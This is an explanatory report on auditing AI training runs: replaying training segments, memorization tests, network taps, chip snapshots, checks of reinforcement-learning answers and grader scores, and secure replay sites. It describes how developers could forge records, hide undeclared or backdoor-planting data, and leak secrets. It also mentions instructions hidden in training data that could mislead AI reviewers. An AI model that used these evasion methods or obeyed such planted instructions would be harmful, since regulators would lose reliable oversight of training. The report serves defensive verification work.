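For the example run, measuring the loss on a million held-out tokens at every checkpoint would cost about $2,000. Storing the weights of all 1,000 checkpoints, without the optimizer states, would take 810 TB and cost $500,000 a year at the storage price used earlier. The auditor can avoid most of the storage cost by running the checks as soon as each checkpoint appears.

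A replay could also match the record even if the declared code does something other than train. Baker and colleagues would therefore require the code to have the structure of ordinary training, with one function that calculates the error on a batch, another that calculates the gradient, and a short update rule that turns the gradients into a change in the weights. The auditor runs each function separately, so that each can use only the information it needs, and recalculates the gradient with independent code. Fast production code may not divide up this neatly, in which case the developer might have to write a second version for the audit, and the auditor would check that the two versions give similar enough results.

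### What the model remembers

Just after a model has trained on a text, it tends to predict that text better than similar text it has never seen. Choi and colleagues used this effect to test segments without replaying them. For a text d and a checkpoint with weights W, they define:

memorization(d, W) = average loss on held-out texts − loss on d

If the model was trained on the texts listed for a segment, its memorization of them should rise between the checkpoints at the start and end of that segment. To test this, the auditor measures the rise for a random sample of the segment's texts and for texts from the whole run, then counts how many of the segment's texts exceed the whole-run median. If the listed texts had nothing to do with the training between those checkpoints, about half would exceed it. In a sample of 100, 65 or more would do so by chance only about 0.2% of the time.

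The main experiments used a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Other experiments used three published Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, whose makers had released the exact order of the training data. On average, memorization of a segment's texts was highest at the checkpoint right after that segment and then faded. The effect was clearer in larger models, sometimes even when only 0.1% of the data was sampled. It was weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low, and almost disappeared at that stage in the smallest Pythia model.

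These tests exposed invented checkpoints, which did not show the expected memorization of their own segment's data. They also exposed the record joined from two runs, because the checkpoints after the join showed no memorization of data from the segments before it.

A related test looks for data that the developer declared but skipped. The auditor finds the 10th percentile of rises among held-out texts. Skipped texts should behave like held-out texts, so about 10% of them should fall below this level too. If 5% of a segment's texts do, the developer skipped at most about half of the segment (5% divided by 10%). Choi and colleagues left 5%, 50% or 95% of the data out of GPT-2 segments, and the test distinguished even the smallest omission from honest training. It was unreliable on the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. A high result doesn't prove that data is missing, so they use the test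 only to choose segments for replay.

Sampling 1% of the data reduced the compute needed for the new tests to 1.3% of the training compute, which would cost $1.3 million for the example run. A large run may need to sample a much smaller share of its data. Each segment of the example run contains about 7.6 million texts of 2,048 tokens, and a test on 1,000 of them would be statistically powerful if the effect is as strong as in the smaller models. Testing 1,000 texts in every segment would cost about $17,000. But these segments are about 30 times as large as those in the GPT-2 experiment, and Choi and colleagues did not test any model with more than 1 billion parameters.

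The main weakness of the memorization test is undeclared data, because the auditor can test only the texts it knows about. Choi and colleagues secretly added either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% of computer code to a single segment of GPT-2's training. The memorization test, run on 1% of the data, found nothing unusual. But the weights had moved noticeably further than in nearby segments, and replaying the segment confirmed that the record was false.

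A smaller addition might not change the weights enough to stand out, and the auditor would then find the segment only by luck. In the example run, 5% of a segment is 780 million tokens, or several thousand books' worth of text. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments, and that it cannot yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors.

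Later work gives auditors more reasons not to rely on memorization alone. *OVIG* describes an attacker that usually passed a memorization test, and it treats replay as more direct evidence of training. Liu and Sharma note that such methods can usually show only that a model trained on certain data, not that it trained on nothing else.

*The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026), a study of memorization in generative models, emphasises that the training and comparison data must come from a random split. Otherwise the model may predict the training texts better because they are easier to predict. Choi and colleagues' scheme meets this condition because the seed determines which data to hold out.

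The order of the training data can also help show where a model came from. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) presents exact statistical tests of whether a language model is independent of another developer's training run. The tests can work with only part of the training transcript, such as the order in which the run used Wikipedia articles. An outside auditor could therefore link a released model to a declared run without seeing the developer's private data. However, the tests need either a lot of text from the model or a set of newly trained models.

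### Tests that the developer can't prepare for

A developer who knows all the checks can try a forgery on them before committing to it. Shavit suggests keeping some tests undisclosed, so that the developer can't be sure a forgery will pass. Such a test doesn't have to be very reliable, since even a small chance of exposure can make a forgery not worth the risk.

Secret tests require little computing, but they make it harder to protect the developer's secrets. Baker and colleagues note that a developer who knows the tests can better check that the auditor takes away only the agreed information. Secret tests also make false alarms harder to resolve, because the developer can't examine the test it failed. If the auditor discloses the test to prove its case, other developers can prepare for it.

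Rechecking old records with later tools has a similar effect. Keeping the weights of all 1,000 checkpoints would let a future auditor apply new loss, weight-change and memorization tests to every segment, but it would not be enough to replay the training exactly.

### Whether other data could explain the same weights

Even when a record is faithful, a different data set could in theory have led to the same result. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) proves that completely different data can account for the same training to within any tolerance above zero. The proof is idealised, because it assumes the developer can choose any batch size and draw as many examples as it likes.

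Forging training data has proved difficult in practice. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) concluded that an auditor could easily detect the existing methods, because the gradients from the substitute data did not match the originals closely enough. Its theoretical analysis found that infinitely many exact substitutes may exist when examples can contain any real numbers, but this does not mean that substitutes made of permissible data can be found. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) bounds the size of the set of substitute examples for linear regression and one-layer networks, which are far simpler than a language model.

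These results favour exact replay over replay with a tolerance. The 2021 proof needs a tolerance above zero, and the flaw found in 2024 would be easier to see if the auditor accepted no difference. Fixing the data in advance makes substitution harder still, because the developer would have to find the substitute data before knowing which weights to match. Neither measure guarantees detection, and old records are worth keeping because a better method of forgery may appear.

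### Evidence that the developer did not write

All the checks so far examine files that the developer prepared, so they can't show that a computation ran on particular chips at a particular time. For example, a developer could run a job once and record it ten times in a data centre's register. Every replay would match because the results are correct, but nine tenths of the declared chip time would be free for other work. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for duplicate entries, but an auditor also needs evidence from the hardware.

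A network tap, a device that copies or hashes the traffic on a data-centre link, can help detect fabricated records. In the designs for AI audits, the tap sends only hashes to the auditor, and the developer keeps the traffic. The auditor later picks some of the hashes, and the developer must produce the matching traffic and show that the declared work explains it.

*The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) compares the places where an auditor could install taps. The links to the outside world carry instructions, training scripts and results. The links to storage show which data the chips read and which checkpoints they saved. The links between chips carry gradients and other intermediate numbers, so they give the most direct evidence of training. Taps on the outside links would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price (under $100,000 for a $1 billion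 data centre), while taps that sample the internal links would cost an estimated 0.2–1.5% ($2–15 million). The same taps could serve many training runs.

The traffic between chips is too heavy to record in full. According to Baker and colleagues, a tap on one link may have to handle 100 GB a second or more, enough to fill a 1 TB drive in ten seconds. The auditor would therefore have to work with random samples.

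The developer must also be sure that the tap doesn't leak its secrets. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a tap for the outside links that works without either side trusting the other's chips. A simple optical splitter gives the developer a copy of everything the tap sends to the auditor, so the developer can recalculate the hashes and check that nothing else left the building. Their paper is a specification, and they estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months.

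Taps on the outside links make it harder to get the results of secret training out unnoticed, though they don't directly prevent the training. They only help if the developer has no other way to send the results. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes blocking hidden channels such as radio signals with enclosures, sensors, jamming and surprise inspections. It estimates that the parts would cost less than 1% as much as the computers.

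Much of the equipment already exists. The German stock exchange uses similar taps to timestamp its network traffic. But Cankaya lists several open problems with the internal links. Splitting an optical signal weakens it, and engineers still have to show that the fastest links can tolerate this. Copper cables inside a rack need special hardware that would take at least a year to develop. Baker and colleagues add that nobody has worked out how to confirm from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared code. Checking one saved checkpoint against the transcript should be much easier, as long as the developer records which part of the traffic contained it.

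The memory snapshots in Shavit's chip-inspection scheme provide evidence from inside the computers. The firmware has to take them at random moments because a developer who could predict the timing could replace the weights just before each one.

At Shavit's rate of one snapshot per chip every ten days, the example run's 16,000 chips would take about 44,000 snapshots in 27 days, or 44 per segment. An auditor who inspected 100 of the chips would obtain about 275 hashes from random points in the run. If training is exactly reproducible, the auditor can replay it to one of those points and compare the hashes. To pass, a fabricated record would have to reproduce the weights at that point, and the developer couldn't know in advance which points the auditor would see.

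The snapshots would slow training only a little. Even if all the other chips waited during each snapshot, hashing would add about three minutes to the whole run, plus the time to copy the data. The greater difficulty is getting trustworthy firmware onto the chips. Chip makers would have to build the logging function and prevent owners from replacing it, and many existing chips lack the necessary security features. The firmware would also have to find the weights in memory and distinguish AI training from other work, such as climate modelling.

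Cankaya describes a way to examine memory without changing the chips. A device on the network requests randomly chosen pieces of the data a server is supposed to hold and times the responses. Reading local memory takes about 100 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server takes one or two microseconds, so a late response suggests the data was elsewhere. The auditor can also fill the memory with random numbers, which leaves no room for hidden data, and check by asking for some of them back. This would occupy a group of servers for tens of minutes. Stopping the whole example run for half an hour would cost about $76,000 in lost time.

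These memory tests are still at an early stage in 2026. According to Cankaya, nobody has yet shown that a device on the network can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's by timing alone. An auditor who wanted hardware evidence soon would do better to start with taps on the outside links, because they are the cheapest option and rely most on existing equipment.

### A true record of harmful data

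If the developer passes all these tests and an exact replay matches every recorded number, the auditor has strong evidence that the declared data produced the model. But the data could still include instructions for cyberattacks or examples that plant a backdoor, so the auditor also has to review its contents. Baker and colleagues treat that review as a separate task.

Nobody can read 15.6 trillion tokens, but an AI model can. A reviewing model with 8 billion parameters would need about 2.5×10^23 operations to read all the example run's data once, which would cost about $660,000. Baker and colleagues suggest several other checks:

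- Compare how often different tokens occur with what is normal for the declared type of data.
- Measure how well an existing model predicts the data, since very unusual material should stand out.
- Trace a sample to its source, such as an old public data set or an outside supplier.
- For synthetic data, examine the program that generated it.

A developer could disguise forbidden material, for example by encoding biological sequences as something else. Someone could also hide a message in a public data set before the developer uses it. Cankaya lists the reliability of AI reviewers as an open problem, partly because the text under review may contain instructions meant to mislead them. Finding backdoors is another open problem, because the training examples that plant them may look harmless.

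If reviewers discover a dangerous document only after training, they can use the committed record to find the step at which the model trained on it. If the document was in segment 412 and the developer still had the checkpoint from step 411,000, the developer could repeat the training from there without the document. For the example run, this would cost $58.9 million.

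## Checking the reinforcement-learning phase

During pretraining, a model learns from text that existed before the run. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training material. A typical round has four steps:

1. The current version of the model writes several answers to each problem in a batch.
2. A grader, which may be a simple program or another model, scores every answer.
3. The developer's computers update the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.
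4. The new version of the model writes the answers for a later round.

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way. In each round, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 256 mathematics and coding problems, and the company used the 4,096 answers for eight updates.

The developer can commit to the problems, grader, code and random seeds in advance, but not to the answers. It has to hash each answer as soon as the model writes it, before any update uses it.

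The hash should also cover the version number of the model that wrote the answer. Generation and updates often overlap, so an auditor who assumed that the newest version wrote every answer would reject honest records. In INTELLECT-2, the answers came from weights at least two rounds old, because sending new weights to all the computers took about 14 minutes. In tests on a smaller model, even a delay of four rounds did no harm.

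### How much compute this phase uses

Reinforcement learning has grown quickly, but developers publish few figures. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* described spending on it as generally small compared with pretraining. By January 2026, *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reported that the leading labs were concentrating on scaling up reinforcement learning.

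The clearest disclosures come from Cursor, which makes coding models. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that the company used more compute on the model after pretraining than went into pretraining. Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* reports that about 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, was used after pretraining. But that figure includes further pretraining on code, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, so the share for reinforcement learning alone was lower.

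A reasonable guess is that reinforcement learning accounts for about half of the training compute of a frontier model in late 2026. The share at any one lab could be very different, since general-purpose models may not follow the pattern of coding models.

Reinforcement learning probably takes a larger share of chip time than of operations. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5–20% of their peak rate in reinforcement learning and 15–35% in pretraining. At the midpoints of these ranges, a reinforcement-learning phase with half of the operations would take two thirds of the chip time.

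### Three checks

The auditor has to establish three things:

- **Outputs:** the stated version of the model wrote the recorded answers.
- **Scores:** the stated grader gave the recorded scores.
- **Updates:** the training used these answers and scores, and nothing else.

A developer needs to defeat only one of these checks. It could insert answers from a forbidden model and score them correctly. It could keep the genuine answers but give high scores to the harmful ones. Or it could record genuine answers and scores and then train on something else.

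### Why reading an answer costs less than writing it

A model has to run about 5,000 times to write a 5,000-token answer, because each token depends on the ones before it. On each run, the chip fetches the weights from memory and is idle for much of the time while they load. An auditor who already has the answer can feed in all the tokens at once, and the model calculates its prediction at every position in a single pass, which keeps the chip much busier.

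Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) report in *DiFR* that checking answers often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as writing them. Jaghouar and colleagues report a gain of up to 100 times for their system. The larger number probably compares the time to write one answer with the time to check it, whereas a busy server writes many answers at once and shares each fetch of the weights among them. Three to five times is the safer range for estimating costs.

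### Comparing tokens with a shared seed

A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. In a common sampling method, the software adds a random number to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. If the auditor knows the seed used to generate the random numbers, it can reproduce them and see which token the software should have picked.

Suppose the logits for "cat" and "dog" are 5.0 and 4.6, and the random numbers are 0.2 and 0.9. The totals are 5.2 and 5.5, so the model should write "dog". If the record contains "cat", the gap is 0.3. In general:

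gap = highest total − total for the recorded token

The gap is zero when the tokens match. Rounding differences can change the choice of token only when two totals are nearly equal, so honest runs rarely produce gaps, and those gaps are usually small. The method, Token-DiFR, caps very large gaps, averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with a limit set from honest runs. The only extra work for the developer is using a known seed.

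Karvonen and colleagues tested it on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. More than 98% of tokens matched in honest runs. With 300 tokens, the method could detect almost perfectly whether someone had compressed the model's weights to four bits. Detecting subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory at lower precision, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For the 30-billion-parameter model, the average gap could reliably reveal a slight increase in the randomness of sampling when the auditor used the same chips and software as the developer, but not when the honest runs came from different types of chip.

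The most relevant test for an audit of reinforcement learning used the right model with the wrong seed. On the two smaller models, 100 to 500 tokens were enough to detect the wrong seed. The target length for answers in INTELLECT-2's main run was 2,000 to 10,000 tokens, so an auditor could probably detect a single inserted answer. A declared rule for choosing seeds also prevents the developer from generating a thousand answers to a problem and recording only the 16 it likes.

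A developer who changes only a few tokens in a genuine answer barely affects the average, so an auditor should also look for individual large gaps. Karvonen and colleagues found these more useful for detecting rare errors.

### Fingerprints of the model's internal state

The developer can also save a fingerprint of the model's activations as it generates text. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) takes the 128 largest values in the last layer once every 32 tokens and encodes them in 258 bytes. It uses the largest values because rounding affects them least. The auditor runs the model on all the answer's tokens in parallel, recalculates the values and counts how many differ noticeably from the saved ones.

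In tests where nothing had been tampered with, run on different chips and software, at most 28 of the 128 values differed in their exponent, the part of a number that gives its rough size. At least 67 values differed when someone had secretly added instructions to the prompt, and at least 125 differed when someone had used a different model. The limit was 38 differences, so the method made no errors in these tests.

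Karvonen and colleagues' own fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, shrinks the set of internal values by multiplying them by a random matrix, much as Liu and Sharma's sketch does with the weights. It detected four-bit compression from only two tokens and matched TOPLOC's accuracy with 25–75% less data.

Fingerprints have a serious weakness here because they show only that the model processed the text, not that it generated it. A developer could take text from anywhere, run it through the declared model and record perfect fingerprints. Token-DiFR is therefore the better choice for the output check, and fingerprints can supplement it.

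Neighbouring versions of the model can also be hard to tell apart. Ong and colleagues warn that small training updates are much harder to detect than a change of model, and versions in consecutive rounds differ by only a few small updates. An approximate check may not distinguish version 500 from version 501. In that case, the auditor has to rely on the update check to show that the sequence of versions is genuine.

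### Sampled checks in a real run

Prime Intellect used TOPLOC because volunteers around the world generated INTELLECT-2's answers on their own computers. The company ran the updates on a cluster it trusted, so here the developer was checking other people's work.

The volunteers' software uploaded the answers with their fingerprints, and the company's validators checked a random subset. They also tested for two ways of cheating that fingerprints would miss:

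- A volunteer could save money by cutting answers short. The validators required each answer to reach the maximum length or end with a stop token to which the model gave a probability above 10%.
- A volunteer could write answers with a small model and use the large one only to make fingerprints. The large model would then find many of the tokens very unlikely, which would show in the distribution of their probabilities.

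A fixed formula determined each volunteer's problems, so nobody could pick the easy ones. If a file failed verification, the volunteer lost a deposit and had to leave the run.

Making the fingerprints slowed generation by about 1%. Checking usually took less than a minute, while collecting enough answers for a round took 22 to 29 minutes. This is good evidence that an output check can keep up with a live run. The score check was much weaker, because the graders ran on the volunteers' computers. The validators checked only that the scores fell within the permitted range, so a volunteer could have reported a wrong answer as correct.

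### Exact replay of outputs

Approximate checks always leave a little freedom, because a developer can choose between nearly tied tokens and blame rounding. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, shows that ordinary software often gives exactly repeatable results if the developer logs five things:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights, in the number format used
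- how the chips divided the work
- the versions of all the software, including any custom programs
- the batch size (the number of texts processed together) at every step

The auditor also needs the sampling settings, such as the seed. The batch size matters because the software may add numbers in a different order for a larger batch. In Cankaya's tests, the content of the other texts in a batch never affected the result, but the number of texts often did. An exact match can therefore also be evidence that the developer wasn't processing undeclared texts. The only truly unrepeatable results came from certain programs for models with weights compressed to whole numbers.

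Cankaya wrote an emulator for auditors who lack the right chips. It reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor (CPU). On Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, it matched every intermediate number in the tested feed-forward blocks for four types of chip, except for some very short texts on the H100. It also matched 71 million numbers in an attention block on an A100, and a complete pass through the model's 36 layers.

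Cankaya estimates that emulation takes at least ten times as long as doing the same arithmetic normally on a CPU, but gives no measured speed. At the speeds Cankaya assumes, matching one H100 running at 40% of its peak rate would take at least 250 large server CPUs. Checking one 5,000-token answer from a model the size of the example run's would take a single CPU about 40 minutes or more. That would be acceptable for settling a dispute, but routine checks would use a lot of compute.

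In an exact replay on real chips, the auditor normally has to repeat the slow process of writing a text token by token, and so loses the saving from reading it in parallel. This is because the two processes round numbers differently. Software like Thinking Machines Lab's could solve this, because it produces the same numbers in training as in generation, and training also reads whole texts in parallel.

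### Scores and updates

Checking a score is easy when the grader is a program. INTELLECT-2 gave one point for a correct answer and subtracted 0.0003 for each token the answer ran over or under its target length. A correct answer of 5,000 tokens with a target of 4,000 scored 0.7, and anyone with the answer and the grader can confirm this. If the grader is a model, the auditor can check its output the same way it checks the trained model's. The auditor should also examine what the grader rewards, because the record could be accurate even if the grader favours harmful answers.

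To check a round's updates, the auditor loads the training state from the start of the round, confirms that the answers and scores match their hashes, and repeats the updates. Cankaya's experiments don't cover this calculation, so the developer needs deterministic training software for the repeated updates to match the originals exactly.

The auditor also has to check the answers the developer discarded. INTELLECT-2 learned by comparing answers to the same problem, so it discarded problems where every answer got the same score. It also typically rejected answers from outdated versions of the model. These rules are sensible, but a developer could steer a model by secretly discarding genuine answers it didn't want the model to learn from. The developer should therefore commit to every answer before scoring it and declare the rules for discarding. The auditor can then apply those rules to the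 recorded scores and include discarded answers in its sample.

### Tools and outside services

Many models now learn to use tools. Cursor, quoted by Willison, reports running hundreds of thousands of isolated coding environments at once. An auditor can replay work in such an environment if the developer saved its starting files and software. However, a test with a time limit may pass on one computer and fail on another.

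Some results can't be reproduced. A web page may have changed, a search engine may rank its results differently, and a person may not give the same rating twice. The auditor also can't repeat the calculations of a grading model that another company runs without having its weights. The developer has to record all these replies when they arrive. During replay, the auditor inserts the recorded replies and checks only the tokens that the trained model wrote.

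Network taps on the data centre's outside links, as in Cankaya's design, make it harder to invent replies later, but a hash of the traffic doesn't show that the source was trustworthy. A developer could set up a website to deliver forbidden text as a search result. The auditor should therefore review recorded replies like any other training data, and compare a sample with the outside service's own logs where possible.

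### What the three checks would cost

Suppose the developer of the example run adds a reinforcement-learning phase that costs another $100 million and has 1,000 rounds. Generation takes 80% of the compute, updates take 15%, and grading and tools take 5%. For comparison, INTELLECT-2 used 4.5 times as many operations for generation as for updates, so generation made up 82% of the two combined. The auditor checks 1% of the answers and their scores, and replays the updates from 28 rounds.

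| Check | Original cost | Share checked | Cost of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs, read in parallel | $80 million | 1% | $160,000–270,000 |
| Scores | $5 million | 1% | $50,000 |
| Updates | $15 million | 2.8% | $420,000 |
| Total | $100 million | | $630,000–740,000 |

If the checks flag every false item they examine, the auditor has a 95% chance of catching at least one of 300 forged answers. The 28 replays give it the same chance of catching a false update if 100 of the rounds contain one, but only a 25% chance if ten do. Raising that to 95% takes 258 replays, which would cost $3.9 million, compared with $25.8 million for the same assurance in pretraining. Replays cost less here because the auditor can repeat an update without generating the answers again.

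Deterministic software would add $240,000 to $1.2 million if it slowed the updates by the 1.6–8.2% measured for pretraining. Saving the training state at the start of every round and keeping it for a month would add about $290,000 at the storage price used earlier. The whole audit, with the basic 28 replays, would then cost roughly $1.2–2.3 million. The output check would cost $800,000 instead of at most $270,000 if the auditor wanted an exact match for the sampled answers and had to regenerate them token by token.

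## Replaying without exposing the model and its data

To replay segment 412 of the example run, a computer needs the weights and optimizer state from step 411,000, the next 15.6 billion tokens of data, the training code and all the settings. Anyone who controls that computer can copy them. The developer could therefore lose control of a $100 million model through an audit with $2.8 million of replay, unless the replay runs in a place that only the verdict can leave.

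### What a replay exposes

Only the exposure of the training data grows in proportion to the sampling rate, because even one short replay requires a full copy of the model, as well as the code and settings.

| Part of the run replayed | Training data opened | Full copies of the model opened | Code and settings opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 single steps | 0.03% (4.7 billion tokens) | 300 | all |
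| 10 segments | 1% (156 billion) | at least 10 | all |
| 28 segments | 2.8% (437 billion) | at least 28 | all |
| 258 segments | 26% (4 trillion) | at least 258 | all |

Later checkpoints are worth more to a thief. If the auditor draws 28 segments at random, the latest one falls around segment 966 on average. Someone who copied the model there could finish training it for about $3.4 million, given suitable data. Even a copy from the middle of the run would save a competitor about $50 million of computing. The auditor can't skip late segments, because the developer could then cheat in them.

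If the developer shuffled its data before training, even a small sample, such as a single batch of 15.6 million tokens, also reveals roughly how much code, mathematics and foreign-language text went into the model.

The code and settings reveal the developer's methods. Scher and Thiergart think that in some situations where states would need verification, this information would be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. But a rival who obtains weights or algorithms can use them immediately, while knowing where a base is doesn't give a rival a weapon.

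A transcript can contain other people's secrets too. If the developer trained on conversations with users, these may include medical records or a government customer's classified intelligence. The developer has to store them until the audit ends, which may conflict with data protection law or with a promise not to keep them. Baker and colleagues suggest several remedies for stored user data:

- Store it only briefly, perhaps for days.
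- Encrypt it and keep it in its owner's country.
- Let large customers keep their own records and supply them on request.
- Keep only a random sample, which the auditor chooses from the hashes.

These remedies were meant mainly for records of a model's use and are less suitable for training. Replaying a training step requires the whole batch, so if a customer withholds or deletes even one conversation in it, the replay will no longer match exactly.

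### Five places to run the replay

| Where the replay runs | What the developer still risks | What the auditor still risks |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor's machines | The auditor, or someone who hacks it, copies everything | Very little |
| The developer's machines | Very little | The machines report a match without repeating the training |
| A cluster that both sides guard | A hidden transmitter or a bribed guard lets secrets out | Tampered chips pass a false segment |
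| Secure enclaves inside chips | A security flaw or a disloyal chip maker exposes the files | Someone steals a signing key and forges verdicts |
| Three isolated systems that must agree | The auditor's system leaks a little information at a time | The developer's system blocks verdicts, or all three share a flaw |

The simplest option is to replay the training on the auditor's own machines. Scher and Thiergart observe that access can often replace technology, since inspectors who are allowed to read all the code don't need special hardware. A company might let its own government replay the training this way if the law punished leaks, but between rival states it would mean handing the model to a rival.

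If the replay runs on the developer's machines, the files stay there. But the developer already has the recorded answer and can return it without training anything. As a partial remedy, Shavit suggests that the auditor ask for details missing from the transcript, such as extra checkpoints between two recorded ones. The developer computes them in its own data centre, and a neutral cluster checks the answers. That cluster could be much simpler because it wouldn't need to handle large-scale training. For now this is only a research idea, and it depends on finding questions that a developer with a false transcript can't answer.

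### A cluster that both sides guard

In Shavit's main proposal, the replay runs on a small cluster with no connection to the outside world and no permanent storage.

1. The auditor gives the cluster the hashes of the checkpoints, data and settings it wants to check.
2. The developer supplies the files.
3. The cluster hashes the files and confirms that they match.
4. It repeats the training and compares the result with the record.
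5. It reports "passed" or "failed". A failure leads to an investigation.

A neutral organisation could run the cluster, or the two sides could oversee it together. Shavit suggests building a separate cluster for each type of training chip, to avoid compatibility problems. The clusters could also test the finished model on agreed benchmarks.

Baker and colleagues describe how the two sides could divide the security work. The auditor supplies, guards and operates the computers, so it has reason to trust the verdict. The developer controls the space around them, where it blocks cables and radio signals, monitors the operators' screens, and makes sure nobody leaves with a storage device. Someone might still bribe a guard, but developers already take that risk in their own data centres.

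An exact replay may require the developer's type of chip, even if the auditor suspects that the manufacturer has hidden a back door in it. Baker and colleagues suggest surrounding such chips with processors and network equipment that the auditor trusts, and comparing the chips' results on test cases with those of other hardware. The auditor could also emulate the suspect chips on trusted ones, but an expert they interviewed estimated that this would cost around 10,000 times as much. At that rate, replaying one step of the example run would cost $1 million instead of $100. Cankaya's later emulator may be cheaper, but Cankaya has not tested it on training.

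The verdict may also be too short to settle a suspicion. Human inspectors could look at intermediate results and design new tests, but they would remember what they saw. Baker and colleagues mention physically isolating inspectors who volunteer to be isolated. AI agents could do the same work and then have their memory wiped, but it is unclear when they will be reliable enough.

### Secure enclaves inside chips

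Some chips have a security feature called Confidential Computing, which runs a program on secret data in a protected area, or enclave. The developer and the auditor would first examine the replay program together. The developer would then encrypt its files so that only this program, on this chip, could decrypt them. The chip would run the program and sign the verdict with a key stored in the chip.

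Nvidia, Huawei and other companies have built or announced enclaves, according to Baker and colleagues. The UK AI Security Institute has used them in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests. Enclaves are therefore the most mature way to protect a replay, at least when the company and the regulator both trust the chip maker.

These hardware protections are much weaker against governments. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security chip in 2020. In 2024, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions of Confidential Computing and related technology. Owners usually can't repair a flaw in the hardware itself after manufacture. A state would also have to trust a chip maker that may be based in the rival country.

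An auditor who houses the enclave can attack it to get at the files, and a developer who houses it can attack it to forge a verdict. An enclave is therefore more useful as extra protection inside a guarded cluster than as a replacement for the cluster. Chips with faulty security would also be much cheaper to replace in such a cluster. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, whereas replacing a cluster of 1,000 would cost $30 million.

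### Three systems that must agree

Cankaya argues that researchers should largely stop trying to build complex chips that two rival states can both trust. A manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing how it treats the silicon, without adding any parts, and even an electron microscope would almost never reveal the change. In Cankaya's design, each side trusts only its own computers, and both sides need to inspect only the simple optical parts that connect those computers.

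The site is inside the developer's data centre, so the files never leave the building, even in encrypted form. A check proceeds as follows.

1. The auditor sends in a challenge, a list of hashes from the record, through an optical fibre that carries light in only one direction. The sending end has a laser but no receiver, and the receiving end has no laser. The developer monitors the fibre for any light coming back.
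2. The developer supplies the matching files and the details needed to repeat the computation.
3. Optical splitters, which can be as simple as glass fibres fused together, send identical copies to at least three systems. The developer trusts one, the auditor another and a third party the last. They come from different suppliers and run different software.
4. Each system checks the hashes, repeats the computation and applies the agreed tests.
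5. The systems compare their verdicts, and nothing leaves unless they agree.
6. On the way out, the developer's equipment converts the light into an electrical signal and back into light. This removes any message hidden in the light itself. The equipment can also send verdicts in batches or at random times, so their timing reveals nothing.
7. Another splitter returns a copy of the outgoing verdict to the auditor's system, which confirms that the developer has not altered it.

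If the replay doesn't match the record, or the three systems disagree, the two sides investigate.

A computer simple enough to trust is too slow to repeat large-scale training. Cankaya therefore divides each system into a small, trusted controller and a set of fast AI chips that don't have to be trusted. For segment 412, the controller would give the fast chips the checkpoint from step 411,000 and the data, but would withhold the recorded checkpoint from step 412,000 so that tampered chips couldn't copy it. The controller itself would then compare their result with the recorded checkpoint.

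This arrangement probably makes the three systems less independent than the design intends. To replay training exactly, all three might need the developer's type of chip, so they would share any flaw in it. If the replay only had to match within a tolerance, the systems could use different types of chip, but a segment close to the limit might pass on one type and fail on another. The systems would then disagree even though nobody had cheated.

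### How much a slow leak can carry

No isolation is perfect. A computer gives off radio waves, sound and small changes in its power use, and a tampered machine could use any of these to send data. Cankaya considers it much more realistic to keep such hidden channels below a few kilobits a second than to eliminate them. At 1 kilobit (1,000 bits) a second, the time needed to leak a secret depends on its size:

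| Secret | Size | Time at 1 kilobit a second | Time at 1 bit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a trillion weights, 8 bits each | 8 trillion bits | about 250 years | about 250,000 years |
| The example run's weights, 16 bits each | 6.5 trillion bits | about 205 years | about 205,000 years |
| Data for one segment | 500 billion bits | 16 years | 16,000 years |
| 1 MB of training code | 8 million bits | 2.2 hours | 93 days |
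| Ten-page description of a training method | 240,000 bits | 4 minutes | 2.8 days |
| List of the main settings | 1,000 bits | 1 second | 17 minutes |

A limit of 1 kilobit a second therefore protects the weights well but barely protects the methods. At their peak rate, 160 H100s need 66 hours for one segment. In that time, a leak of 1 kilobit a second could carry 30 MB, enough for a thousand copies of the ten-page description. To prevent even one copy from leaking, the two sides would have to keep the leak below about 1 bit a second.

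Cankaya suggests the kilobit target for the whole data centre, where the developer might secretly send out the results of forbidden work. The replay site needs much stricter protection because it contains a programmable machine that belongs to the auditor and works directly on the developer's secrets, so leaking even a few bits could matter. But the whole site might fit into three server racks, which are far easier to guard than a data centre.

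Wiping the machines after every replay would also limit the damage, because a tampered system couldn't store secrets and send them out slowly over months. Working memory takes tens of minutes to wipe, but Cankaya estimates that solid-state drives take hours. A site without permanent storage, like the one Shavit describes, would avoid that delay.

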